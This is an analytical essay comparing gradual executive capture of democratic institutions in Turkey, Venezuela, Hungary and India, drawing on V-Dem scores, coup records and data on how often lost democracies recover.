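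The army was the main obstacle to a lasting AKP government. Generals had overthrown governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and forced out one led by an Islamist party in 1997. In April 2007 the general staff posted a warning on its website against the AKP's choice of president, Abdullah Gül. Erdoğan called an early election, won 47% of the vote, and had parliament elect Gül anyway. A year later six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP, one short of the seven the law required.

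The ERT dates the start of Turkey's decline to 2007. That year, Erdoğan's allies began to remove his opponents from the army. These allies were followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, many of whom worked in the police and courts. Prosecutors accused hundreds of officers, journalists and academics of plotting coups. In July 2011 the chief of staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force resigned together, which let the government choose their successors. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers in the "Sledgehammer" case, largely on forged documents. The plan supposedly dated from 2003, but some of the files used a typeface that Microsoft released to the public years later. A retrial acquitted the defendants in 2015, but by then other officers had their jobs.

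In September 2010, Erdoğan changed the judiciary through a referendum, in which 58% of voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 17 and the board that appoints judges and prosecutors from 7 to 22. Some liberals who distrusted Erdoğan voted yes because the same package ended the legal immunity of the generals behind the 1980 coup. The vote fits well with Haggard and Kaufman's argument that backsliding leaders benefit from moving in small steps because this divides their opponents.

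In 2013 a protest against building over Gezi Park in Istanbul spread across the country. Police put it down with tear gas and mass arrests, and at least eight people died. That December Gülen's followers turned against the government, and prosecutors and police officers opened a corruption investigation that reached the sons of three ministers. Erdoğan called the investigation a judicial coup. His government reassigned thousands of police officers, replaced the prosecutors, and gave the justice minister more power over the judicial board.

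Maerz and colleagues date the breakdown of Turkish democracy to 2014, twelve years after the AKP's first victory and seven after the decline began. Turkey's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.4 in 2010 to about 0.1 in 2020.

### The failed coup of July 2016 and the new constitution

Erdoğan became president in 2014 and wanted to turn a largely ceremonial office into an executive one, but he lacked the votes in parliament. The AKP lost its majority in June 2015, partly because the pro-Kurdish HDP campaigned against his plan and entered parliament with 13% of the vote. No coalition formed, and the AKP won its majority back in a repeat election in November. It now had 317 seats, 13 short of the number needed to put a constitutional change to a referendum.

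On the night of 15 July 2016 a faction of the armed forces blocked the Bosphorus bridges, bombed parliament and sent soldiers to the hotel where Erdoğan had been staying. Most senior commanders refused to join. Erdoğan appeared on television through a video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go into the streets. About 250 people died opposing the coup, which had collapsed by morning. The government blamed Gülen, who denied ordering it.

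The next day the judicial board suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. Johannes Hahn, then the EU's enlargement commissioner, said it looked as though the government had prepared the lists beforehand. Within a week Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years and let him rule by decree. The government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees, including about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. It discharged about 150 generals and admirals, more than two in five of the total, and closed over 150 media outlets. The purge also reached people with no link to Gülen. In November 2016 police arrested the two leaders of the HDP, which had condemned the coup.

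Erdoğan then gained the votes he needed to put an executive presidency to a referendum. The nationalist MHP had opposed the change, but three months after the coup attempt its leader, Devlet Bahçeli, offered to help. On 16 April 2017, with the state of emergency still in force, 51.4% voted yes. During the count, the election council decided to accept ballots that lacked the required stamp. The constitutional changes abolished the post of prime minister, let the president issue decrees, and gave the president and parliament control over every appointment to the judicial board.

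V-Dem's researchers consider Turkish democracy to have broken down two years before the coup attempt, so the attempt did not end it. It did give Erdoğan emergency powers, which he used to purge the institutions he had been reshaping for a decade within weeks. It also brought him the ally he needed to make the change permanent.

### Turkey in late 2026

After 2017 the government still lost some elections, though not the presidency. Ekrem İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP), then the main opposition party, won Istanbul in March 2019. The election council annulled the result, and he won the rerun by about 800,000 votes. The CHP made further gains in the 2024 local elections.

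Police arrested İmamoğlu on 19 March 2025, a day after Istanbul University annulled the degree he needed to run for president. Dawn's *Istanbul's jailed mayor goes on trial in graft case* (2026) reports that he went to prison on the day his party named him its candidate. His trial on 142 charges, alongside more than 400 other defendants, began in March 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial* reports that prosecutors are seeking a sentence of between 828 and 2,352 years. He denies the charges, and the government maintains that the courts are independent. Human Rights Watch disagrees and, according to Meta.mk's *Градоначалникот на Истанбул, Имамоглу, на судење за корупција*, noted that the wide investigations of leading CHP figures began after Akın Gürlek, now justice minister, became Istanbul's chief prosecutor.

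In May 2026 an appeals court in Ankara annulled the 2023 CHP congress that had elected Özgür Özel as party leader, citing irregularities, and reinstated his predecessor, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan. A lower court had dismissed the case as moot because the party had since re-elected Özel. *Turkish appeals court removes CHP leadership, reinstates Kılıçdaroğlu*, in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that the judges also invalidated every congress held since 2023, which removed the lower court's grounds for dismissal.

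Özel's supporters tried to use the party's rules to remove Kılıçdaroğlu. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group run by Turkish exiles, reports in *Ousted main opposition leader says he is establishing new party* that 833 delegates signed a demand for a new congress, but Kılıçdaroğlu's administration did not call one. In July Özel and most of the CHP's members of parliament left to found the New Party.

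The ruling may also help Erdoğan stand again in 2028. The constitution limits a president to two terms, but he may run once more if parliament calls an early election during his second. That takes 360 of the 600 votes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تركيا* counts 332 seats for Erdoğan's alliance and its two small partners, and reports that Kılıçdaroğlu, the leader whom the court reinstated, has promised the support of the CHP's remaining 43 members for any proposal to hold the election early. Their support would bring the total to 375 and could allow Erdoğan to run, though Özel also wants an early election because he expects to win it.

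Daily Sabah's *Turkish opposition leader keeps pushing for early election* reports that Özel has admitted the New Party may not qualify in time. It also says that parliament may lift his immunity so that prosecutors can pursue a corruption case. The Council of State has upheld the annulment of İmamoğlu's degree. Nord and colleagues consider Turkey's episode of autocratization finished, but their scores end in 2025. The government's actions since then suggest that it still sees elections as a threat.

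### Venezuela from the 1999 constitution to the coup of 2002

Hugo Chávez, who began the gradual capture of Venezuela's government, had earlier led a failed coup. In February 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he tried to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez, and other officers tried again that November. Chávez spent two years in prison before the next president dropped the charges. He won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote, after two decades of economic decline had discredited the established parties.

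Chávez took office in February 1999 without a majority in Congress. He got around Congress by proposing an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for one, but the Supreme Court allowed him to ask voters for it. His supporters won more than 90% of the seats under an electoral system that his own advisers had designed. The assembly then stripped Congress of most of its powers and set up a commission to dismiss judges. After the Supreme Court accepted this too, its president, Cecilia Sosa, said that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered, and she resigned.

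In December 1999, 72% of voters approved Venezuela's new constitution, with turnout under half. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election, and replaced the two chambers of Congress with a single National Assembly. It also ended the legislature's power to approve senior military promotions, leaving the president in control of officers' careers.

Some officers still turned against him. In April 2002 Chávez dismissed managers of the state oil company, PDVSA, on live television. Business leaders and trade unions called a general strike, and on 11 April a huge march headed for the presidential palace. Shooting broke out, and 19 people died. Chávez had ordered the army to take control of the streets, but generals refused and detained him. The next day Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, declared himself president and dissolved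 the National Assembly and the Supreme Court. Many of the officers who had removed Chávez withdrew their support because of that decree. Paratroopers under General Raúl Baduel demanded Chávez's return, crowds surrounded the palace, and he was back in office early on 14 April.

### Oil, courts and the National Assembly

Chávez was conciliatory at first and reinstated the PDVSA managers. But in December 2002, oil workers and managers joined a two-month strike aimed at forcing him out. When it failed, he dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the workforce, and replaced them with people who would follow his orders. This gave him direct control of the country's main source of money as oil prices began a long rise.

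Judges resisted as well. In August 2002 the Supreme Court ruled by 11 votes to 8 that there were no grounds to try four senior officers over the coup. In May 2004 Chávez's majority in the National Assembly enlarged the court from 20 justices to 32 and allowed itself to appoint them by a simple majority. By the end of the year it had filled 17 seats with its own choices. Chávez needed more than two years after the failed coup to gain secure control of the court. Turkey's judicial board, which Erdoğan had captured before the coup attempt against him, suspended thousands of judges in a single day.

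The opposition helped Chávez by boycotting the 2005 legislative election, which left his allies with every seat. He still lost a 2007 referendum on a package that would have abolished presidential term limits, but he put the limits to voters again in 2009 and won. Baduel, whose soldiers had rescued Chávez in 2002, campaigned against the 2007 package. Military prosecutors charged him with corruption, and he died in custody in 2021.

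Chávez died in March 2013, and his vice-president, Nicolás Maduro, narrowly won the election to succeed him. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the National Assembly's 167 seats, exactly enough for the two-thirds majority needed to replace justices or rewrite the constitution. The outgoing Assembly then appointed 13 more justices. The court suspended several newly elected members, which ended the two-thirds majority. When the new Assembly seated them anyway, the court declared it in contempt and annulled almost everything it passed.

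Haggard and Kaufman argue that a leader cannot make crucial changes to laws and institutions without a compliant legislature. Maduro managed without one for five years because an earlier, compliant legislature had already given his movement control of the supreme court. In March 2017 the court announced it would take over the Assembly's powers. Luisa Ortega, the attorney general and until then a government loyalist, called this a break with the constitution, and the court withdrew part of its ruling. Maduro responded by calling elections for a new constituent assembly, which the opposition boycotted. The company that supplied the voting machines said the official turnout was inflated by at least a million votes. The new body dismissed Ortega at its first session, and she fled the country.

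In July 2024 Maduro stood for a third term. The authorities had barred María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition leader, so the opposition ran a retired diplomat, Edmundo González. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 51% but never published results by polling station. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, and they showed González winning by about two to one. The Supreme Court endorsed the official result.

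### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Maduro in Caracas, but his government stayed in power. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over two days later, and that her brother, Jorge Rodríguez, still leads both the National Assembly and the ruling party.

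Eleven months later, Venezuela has no election date. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that Washington wants new members on the Supreme Court by the end of the year and on the electoral council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. The vote can be delayed until she does. The American plan thus begins with the two institutions that kept Maduro in office in 2024.

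The people who captured the Venezuelan state no longer hold all the power in Caracas. The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) quotes a New Yorker writer saying "everyone knows" the Americans there are running the country. It also mentions polls suggesting that opposition leader Machado would win an election by at least thirty points. She returned in October after more than ten months abroad, but the talks between the government and other opposition politicians exclude her. In The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026), she says she can move about freely, which was unthinkable a few months earlier, but that the state still watches its opponents and holds more than 400 political prisoners.

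Capture in Venezuela has therefore outlasted one leader's death and another's removal by a foreign army. V-Dem's scores don't yet cover 2026, but for 2025 Nord and colleagues put Venezuela in the world's lowest group on the Liberal Democracy Index, alongside China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia.

### How long capture took

| | Turkey | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Leader or party took office | 2002 | 1999 |
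| Failed coup against it | July 2016 | April 2002 |
| Democracy ended | 2014 (V-Dem) | About 2006 (Polity) |
| First year that Freedom House rated "not free" | 2017 | 2016 |
| Election that last cost the government its majority | June 2015 | December 2015 |

By the measures in the third row, capture took about twelve years in Turkey and seven in Venezuela. But both governments lost their parliamentary majorities after those measures had stopped counting their countries as democracies. By the stricter test of whether voters could still remove the incumbent, Venezuela's capture was complete only around 2017, eighteen years after Chávez took office. Turkey's date is harder to determine, because Erdoğan won the 2023 presidential run-off by only four points and the courts jailed his strongest rival two years later.

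### Whose cooperation the leaders needed

Neither Erdoğan nor Chávez began with enough loyal people. Erdoğan needed police officers and prosecutors to break the generals' power, judges to convict them, and later the nationalists' votes in parliament. Chávez needed soldiers who would obey him, justices who would let him bypass Congress, and technicians who would keep producing oil. People had to do this work in both countries, and some of them refused at almost every stage. AI might one day do some of it instead.

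Erdoğan and Chávez both overcame refusals by using institutions they already controlled. Erdoğan used prosecutors against military officers, then used the police and the justice ministry against the prosecutors when they turned on him. Chávez used the constituent assembly against Congress and the National Assembly against the Supreme Court, and Maduro later used the Supreme Court against the National Assembly. The order differed, but in each country early control of one institution made the next refusal easier to overcome.

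Financial pressure and rewards also helped both governments secure control. In 2009 Turkey's tax authorities fined the Doğan group, owner of the newspaper Hürriyet and other critical media, about $2.5 billion. Doğan sold its newspapers and television channels in 2018 to a conglomerate close to the government. In Venezuela, Maduro gave generals control of food distribution and, in 2017, of the state oil company PDVSA, so officers who might have removed him had a great deal to lose.

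Business did not always cooperate, but neither government changed course. The president installed in Venezuela's failed coup came from the country's main business federation. Istanbul's stock exchange fell more than 6% on the day of the CHP ruling, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*.

### What coup counts include and leave out

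Both coups failed by Powell and Thyne's rules, since even Chávez was out of power for less than two days. The American capture of Maduro doesn't count as a coup under the same rules, because foreign forces carried it out.

Turkey was a democracy for roughly 31 years before 2014, and Venezuela for about 47 years before 2006. A coup count includes these nearly 80 democracy-years but no losses, which lowers the estimated hazard, while a count of breakdowns includes two losses over the same years. The dates in the coup record are also misleading. Someone who knew only that Turkey's 2016 coup failed could reasonably conclude that its democracy had survived, but by V-Dem's measure it had already ended.

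Both failed coups gave the leader a reason many citizens accepted for purging the army. They also linked the opposition with violence, even though Turkey's opposition parties condemned the coup. An attempted coup can therefore raise the chance of a takeover by the incumbent, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent dangers will miss this connection.

Failed coups do not always help incumbents. Pérez survived two in 1992, but in May 1993 the Supreme Court found grounds to try him for misusing public funds, and the Senate suspended him from office. Maerz and colleagues count Venezuela's decline in 1992 among the few that democracy survived. Pérez did not control the court or the Senate, and he had no loyal majority to help him gain control. The two later cases are also well known because the leaders succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. They support the narrower conclusion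 that a failed coup is most useful to a leader who already controls, or can soon control, the bodies that decide who was to blame.

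## Hungary and India: gradual capture through elected majorities

The coup datasets record failed attempts in Turkey and Venezuela. Powell and Thyne, whose data begin in 1950, list no attempt in Hungary or India, but by V-Dem's scores both democracies have broken down. Among countries that were stable before their current democratic decline began, Nord and colleagues find the largest total decline in Hungary and the third largest in India.

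| | Hungary | India |
|---|---|---|
| Election that gave the leader his majority | April 2010 | May 2014 |
| First year of decline in the ERT | 2010 | 2009 |
| LDI just before the decline | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| LDI in 2025 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| EDI in 2025 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Year of breakdown, by V-Dem's latest dating | 2018 | 2017 |

The scores before the decline come from adding the total fall to the 2025 score.

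### Hungary from the 2010 landslide to the breakdown of 2018

Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 1998 to 2002, returned to power when his party, Fidesz, won the April 2010 election. Eight years of Socialist-led government had ended in a recession and an international bailout, and a Socialist prime minister had admitted in a leaked recording that his party had lied to voters. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic partner won 53% of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats, just over two-thirds. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could change any part of the constitution without a referendum. As long as 258 MPs stayed loyal, Orbán could carry out his plans without the agreement of judges or opposition parties. An older clause required four-fifths of MPs to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution, but Fidesz repealed that clause with its two-thirds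 majority.

Fidesz first targeted the Constitutional Court. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each party nominated its judges, so government and opposition had to agree. Fidesz gave the parties seats on the committee in proportion to their strength in parliament, which let it nominate judges alone. That autumn the court struck down a 98% tax on severance pay because it applied retroactively. Within weeks parliament took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 judges whom Fidesz had chosen alone were in the majority.

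Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44 on 18 April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the bill. The Socialists and the green party boycotted the vote. The constitution and the laws that accompanied it gave Orbán's appointees terms of nine years as chief prosecutor and twelve as constitutional judges. Parliament also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. It reorganised the Supreme Court, which cut short the term of the court's president, András Baka, who had criticised the government's judicial reforms. According to East Journal's *UNGHERIA*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that his removal was a reprisal. A 2013 amendment added to the constitution several measures that the Constitutional Court had annulled, and barred the court from reviewing the content of future amendments.

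Fidesz rewrote the electoral law in December 2011. It cut parliament to 199 seats, 106 of them for single-member districts, and replaced two rounds of voting with one, so opposition parties could no longer unite behind the strongest challenger after a first round. Many mixed systems compensate losing parties by adding the votes for their defeated district candidates to their national list. The new law also added each winning candidate's margin over the runner-up to the winning party's list. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the list vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

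Media capture took longer because it depended on private owners. Fidesz chose every member of a new regulator, the Media Council, which awards broadcasting licences. State advertising went to friendly outlets, and businessmen close to Orbán bought others. One of them, Lajos Simicska, fell out with him in 2015, and Simicska's newspaper and television channel turned against the government. The state stopped advertising with them, other loyal owners replaced him, and he sold his businesses after the 2018 election. The largest opposition daily, *Népszabadság*, closed in October 2016, and within weeks a company linked to a childhood friend of Orbán's acquired its publisher. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets gave them to a single foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance.

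V-Dem's latest data place the breakdown of Hungarian democracy in 2018, eight years after Fidesz took power. Fidesz had made most of its legal changes by 2013, so the elections and media that V-Dem's experts rated kept getting worse for years afterward. A forecaster watching only for the breakdown would have noticed it five years after the decisive votes in parliament.

### The election of April 2026

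Orbán won again in 2022 with 54% of the vote against a joint opposition list. Péter Magyar, the challenger who later beat him, had moved in Fidesz circles for years and had been married to Orbán's justice minister. Magyar broke with the party in February 2024, after journalists revealed that Hungary's president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. Four months later his party, TISZA, won about 30% in the European elections, and most of the voters who wanted Orbán gone soon supported it.

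On 12 April 2026 TISZA won 53.6% of the vote to 37.8% for Fidesz, with nearly all ballots counted, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. TISZA's preliminary count of 138 of the 199 seats later rose to 141. PISM puts turnout at a record 79.5%. Many people had doubted that Orbán would accept defeat, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early that night. He left office in May.

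Orbán's electoral law helped to make his defeat larger. If seats had been allocated in proportion to votes, TISZA would have won about 107, enough to govern but far short of the 133 needed to change the constitution. Rules that favour the largest party protect a leader only while that party is his own. Orbán's rules gave Fidesz two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote in 2014, but this time they helped TISZA.

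Incumbents occasionally lose unfair elections, so Orbán's defeat does not show that Nord and colleagues, whose scores end in 2025, were wrong to call Hungary an electoral autocracy. The 16-point margin left little room to dispute the count, and a closer result might have been a much harder test of his willingness to leave office.

### Hungary under Magyar

Many of Orbán's appointees stayed in office after he left. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz MPs had elected in 2024, could send laws to a Constitutional Court full of Fidesz nominees, and the Fiscal Council could veto the budget. A government with an ordinary majority would have had to work around them for years. TISZA could remove them by rewriting the constitution, the same method Fidesz had used to install its own people.

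In June Hungary's parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting time served since 1990. Orbán has served 20. Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* reports that Fidesz called the limit retroactive and aimed at one man, while TISZA replied that the limit would apply to Magyar too. Parliament also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had created to investigate supposed foreign interference, mostly foreign funding of civil society groups.

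A much broader amendment, the seventeenth to Orbán's constitution, passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. ProTV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists its provisions. It ended Sulyok's term, restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, and let the court elect its own president and review budget and tax laws again. It abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, created an office to recover public assets, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. It also barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament, or won three parliamentary elections, from standing again, which disqualifies several leading Fidesz politicians. TISZA had never run for parliament before 2026, so the rule will barely affect it for a decade.

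Sulyok said the procedure violated the rule of law and the separation of powers, but he signed the amendment on 18 July. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he felt he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. Magyar had already said that if Sulyok refused, parliament would remove him and the speaker would sign in his place.

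Human Rights Watch said the amendment recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International argued that Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure. Baka, the former Supreme Court president, defended the amendment. In Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, he accepts that a country with a working rule of law could not use such measures, but says that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state and placed officials to preserve the old system after an electoral defeat. His argument is serious, but on 11 August parliament elected him to the presidency, which the amendment had vacated.

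Péter Polt, Orbán's chief prosecutor for fifteen years and then president of the Constitutional Court, left the court on 1 September with three other judges. Vallach reports in *Polt skončil na poste predsedu maďarského Ústavného súdu* that Fidesz had asked the court to overturn the new age limit, but it rejected the petition for lack of jurisdiction. In 2013, Fidesz itself had removed the court's power to review the content of constitutional amendments.

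Magyar's government has also suspended the public broadcasters, which Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes as a pause for reflection. Heitzer's review of the first hundred days concludes that Magyar is taking Orbán's system apart with its own tools. Early signs suggest that not all the new office-holders will follow orders. Baka nominated a chief prosecutor without consulting TISZA, and 138 MPs voted the candidate down. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wahl des Oberstaatsanwalts im Parlament gescheitert* reports that Baka called the defeat a sign of working democracy and said he would keep nominating candidates without consulting any party.

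The planned electoral law will be a better test of TISZA's intentions than its treatment of Fidesz's appointees. Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports that the party wants to introduce a more proportional system within two years, which would make another two-thirds majority unlikely. TISZA would then be giving up the advantage that made the rest of its programme possible. If it dropped the law while the ban on long-serving MPs was still in force, the comparison with Fidesz would be much harder to dismiss.

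### Why India's decline begins before Modi

V-Dem's researchers date India's decline from 2009, when Manmohan Singh of the Congress party was prime minister. Narendra Modi did not take office until May 2014. Nord and colleagues name no event from 2009, and they blame the decline on Modi and his Hindu-nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

Both can be true under the ERT's rules. An episode can stay open through several years of little change, so one small loss in 2009 and another by 2014 would be enough to make the decline under Modi part of an episode that began under Singh. According to Madhyamam, the 2021 edition of V-Dem's data gave India an LDI of 0.57 in 2013 and 0.34 in 2020. The latest edition puts India at 0.57 in 2008. Scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, but these imply that nearly all of the fall came after 2013.

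Modi's government used some laws that earlier governments had created. A section of the information technology law that took effect in 2009 made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. A 2010 law on foreign donations made it easier for officials to cut off civil society groups' money. The published scores don't show whether either law influenced V-Dem's experts.

### Media, civil society and opposition since 2014

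The BJP won 282 of the 543 lower-house seats with 31% of the vote in 2014, and 303 seats with 37% in 2019. Modi's government relied on ordinary laws and the agencies that enforce them rather than writing a new constitution.

V-Dem's 2019 report, quoted in Counterview (2019), described growing self-censorship in India, harassment of journalists, and the government's use of the foreign-donations law to restrict which organisations could operate. Parliament tightened that law in 2020, and Amnesty International closed its Indian operations the same month, after the authorities froze its bank accounts. Police arrested the journalist Siddique Kappan on his way to report on a rape case and held him for more than two years under an anti-terrorism law. In December 2022, a company owned by Gautam Adani, a billionaire widely seen as close to Modi, took control of the news channel NDTV. Tax officials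 searched the BBC's Indian offices in February 2023, weeks after it broadcast a documentary critical of Modi.

Pressure on opposition politicians came mostly through criminal cases. In March 2023 a court in Gujarat, Modi's home state, sentenced Rahul Gandhi, the most prominent Congress leader, to two years in prison for defaming people with the surname Modi. Two years is the shortest sentence that disqualifies an MP, and he lost his seat the next day. The Supreme Court suspended the conviction in August, and he returned to parliament. The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, arrested two opposition chief ministers in early 2024, including Arvind Kejriwal of Delhi four weeks before the general election began. Tax officials froze Congress's bank accounts in the same period. The government says its agencies follow the evidence.

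Parliament also changed how India chooses its election commissioners. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a panel of the prime minister, the opposition leader and the chief justice should choose them until parliament passed a law on the subject. The law parliament passed that December replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister, so the government now has two of the three votes.

### The 2024 election

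The BJP went into the 2024 election hoping for 370 seats and won 240, which left it 32 short of a majority. Its share of the vote barely changed, falling from 37.4% in 2019 to 36.6%. It lost 63 seats mainly because most of the large opposition parties had agreed not to run against each other in many districts. Modi stayed in office with the support of smaller parties, chiefly one from Andhra Pradesh and one from Bihar.

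Defenders of India's democratic record have good reason to cite this result. The government accepted a setback it had spent heavily to avoid, and no serious observer claimed that it had made up the vote totals. The result is weaker evidence that the contest was fair. One chief minister campaigned on temporary bail, another spent the campaign in jail, and the party with the largest share of the money and friendly television coverage still came first. Modi's government has not yet lost a national election outright, so how it would respond is unknown.

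### The dispute over calling India an autocracy

V-Dem has changed its date for the end of Indian democracy. Its 2021 report placed it in 2019, according to The Wire. Its 2025 report moved the date to 2017 and called the classification uncertain for 2015 to 2018, as The Wire (2025) reported. The 2026 report calls India "an electoral democracy since 2017", which is almost certainly a slip. Nord and colleagues discuss India under a heading for countries that are now autocracies, name it among the world's most populous electoral autocracies, and list it as one in their table of countries.

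Their scores match the table, not the slip. An electoral democracy needs an EDI above 0.5, and India's was 0.38 in 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.046. That is about 2.6 standard deviations below the threshold, too far for ordinary measurement error to explain, and the table does not mark India as a borderline case. The standard deviation does not account for any bias the experts share.

India's government rejects such ratings of its democracy. In 2021 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed V-Dem and Freedom House as "self-appointed custodians of the world", according to Scroll.in's *India among ‘worst autocratisers’ in recent years, says Sweden’s V-Dem Institute*. Article 14 reports that the chairman of the upper house refused to let an opposition MP ask about V-Dem's report, saying such rankings were political. The prime minister's economic advisers objected more carefully.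 EAC-PM (2023) showed that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which is meant to combine expert opinion with surveys, has had no new survey data for India since 2012 and has relied on experts alone. V-Dem also relies mainly on experts for the questions at issue.

Critics of V-Dem's assessment of India have their best argument in comparisons with the country's own past. Nord and colleagues say that democracy for the average person in South and Central Asia is back at its 1976 level, and that India accounts for much of the fall. In 1976 India was under the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed tens of thousands of opponents, censored newspapers and postponed a general election. In 2025, India holds its elections on time, and opposition parties govern several of its states. Anyone who thinks the two periods are plainly different has reason to doubt either the scores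 or how V-Dem combines them.

Several scholars accept that India has become less free but still call it a democracy. Ashutosh Varshney, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that its elections remain competitive while freedoms between elections have shrunk. Rahul Verma, writing in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, thought that reports of Indian democracy's death were exaggerated. The Quint's *'One of the Worst Autocratisers'* calls V-Dem's verdict worth heeding but "a bit premature". The Economist Intelligence Unit had lowered India's score but still called it a "flawed democracy" in 2021.

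Natsika and Lindberg of V-Dem told the Carter Center (2023) that India still has multiparty elections, power in the hands of elected officials, and some freedom of association and expression, but that these had deteriorated enough for it to lose its place among the democracies. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much deterioration ends a democracy. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs arbitrary in a commentary printed with the 2026 report.

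I think V-Dem's evidence of a large decline is convincing, but its label is less so. A count of breakdowns has to classify India as either a breakdown or a survivor, and researchers who care about that choice should publish their results both ways. For a forecaster concerned with lasting power, the open question is whether a BJP government would leave office after losing a national election. The next national election is due by 2029.

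### Whose cooperation the leaders needed, and which checks held

Orbán needed few people to change the rules. His MPs voted together, the party leadership chose who could stand, and each new law made it easier to appoint loyalists. He had more trouble with businessmen such as Simicska, and an insider's defection eventually cost him power. Hungary's own courts did little to stop him after 2013, and the EU constrained him more. Its Court of Justice ruled against the early retirement of judges in 2012, although many of their posts had been filled by then, and from 2022 the EU withheld billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law. Opposition parties won Budapest in 2019, and officials counted the votes honestly in 2026.

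Modi's government has needed the continuing help of many more people, including tax officers, federal investigators, police and judges. Some judges refused. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given the government a say in appointing them. In February 2024 it struck down a scheme for anonymous political donations, but by then the scheme had run for six years and the BJP had collected about half the money. India's federal structure has held up better than any institution in Hungary. Chief ministers from opposition parties control their states' police, and the BJP can lose power in a state without the goodwill of the government in Delhi.

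Amending India's constitution requires two-thirds of those voting in each house of parliament, and some provisions also need the approval of half the states. The BJP has never come close to a two-thirds majority on its own. Even in 2019, its best year, Modi's whole alliance won 353 seats in the lower house, nine short of two-thirds.

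## How often a lost democracy is recovered

Hungary's voters removed their government eight years after the date V-Dem gives for the end of democracy there. To estimate the risk that leaders seize power and keep it, a forecaster needs to know how common such recoveries are.

### U-turns since 1900

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest count. It covers what V-Dem now calls *U-turns*, in which a decline in democracy is followed closely by democratization. To qualify, a country's EDI must fall by at least 0.10, the ERT's threshold, and then rise by at least 0.10, with the rise beginning no more than five years after the fall ends.

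The five-year limit is admittedly arbitrary, and it treats two similar periods in Argentina differently. Military governments ruled for about seven years from 1966 and again from 1976. Democratization began five years after the decline ended in the first case and six years after in the second, so only the first counts as a U-turn. But the democracy that returned in 1973 fell within three years, while the one that returned in 1983 has lasted.

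The researchers found 98 U-turns in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, equal to 48% of the 204 declines that had ended. In 68 of them the country came back to within 0.10 of its earlier score, in 23 it finished well above that score, and in 7 well below. The average U-turn took nine years, with about three years of decline, two and a half at the bottom and almost four of recovery. The published version (2025) adds a year of data and raises the count to 102, or 52% of the declines that had ended. In that version, 90% of U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level, down from 93%.

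The share of declines that turn around seems to have risen from 42% before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) to 70% since (32 of 46). I think the second figure is too high because it leaves out 40 declines that were still running at the end of 2022, including Hungary's and India's. Declines that reverse quickly are counted as finished sooner than those that drag on. If none of the 40 turned around, the recent share would be 32 of 86, or 37%.

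Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues calculated that about 28 of the 40 would turn around if the recent trend continued. Democracy Report 2026 lists ten U-turns under way, only five of which began recovering after 2022. So far, recoveries are well behind the projected pace, though three years is a short test because in an average U-turn, democracy declines and then stagnates for more than five years before it recovers.

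### Breakdown followed by recovery

The ERT's finding that most declining democracies break down is compatible with these figures, because a democracy can break down and later recover. Of the 98 U-turns, 44 began in democracies, and in 39 of those the country became an autocracy before it turned around. Turkey's democracy, for example, ended in a coup in 1980, but the country was holding elections again by 1983.

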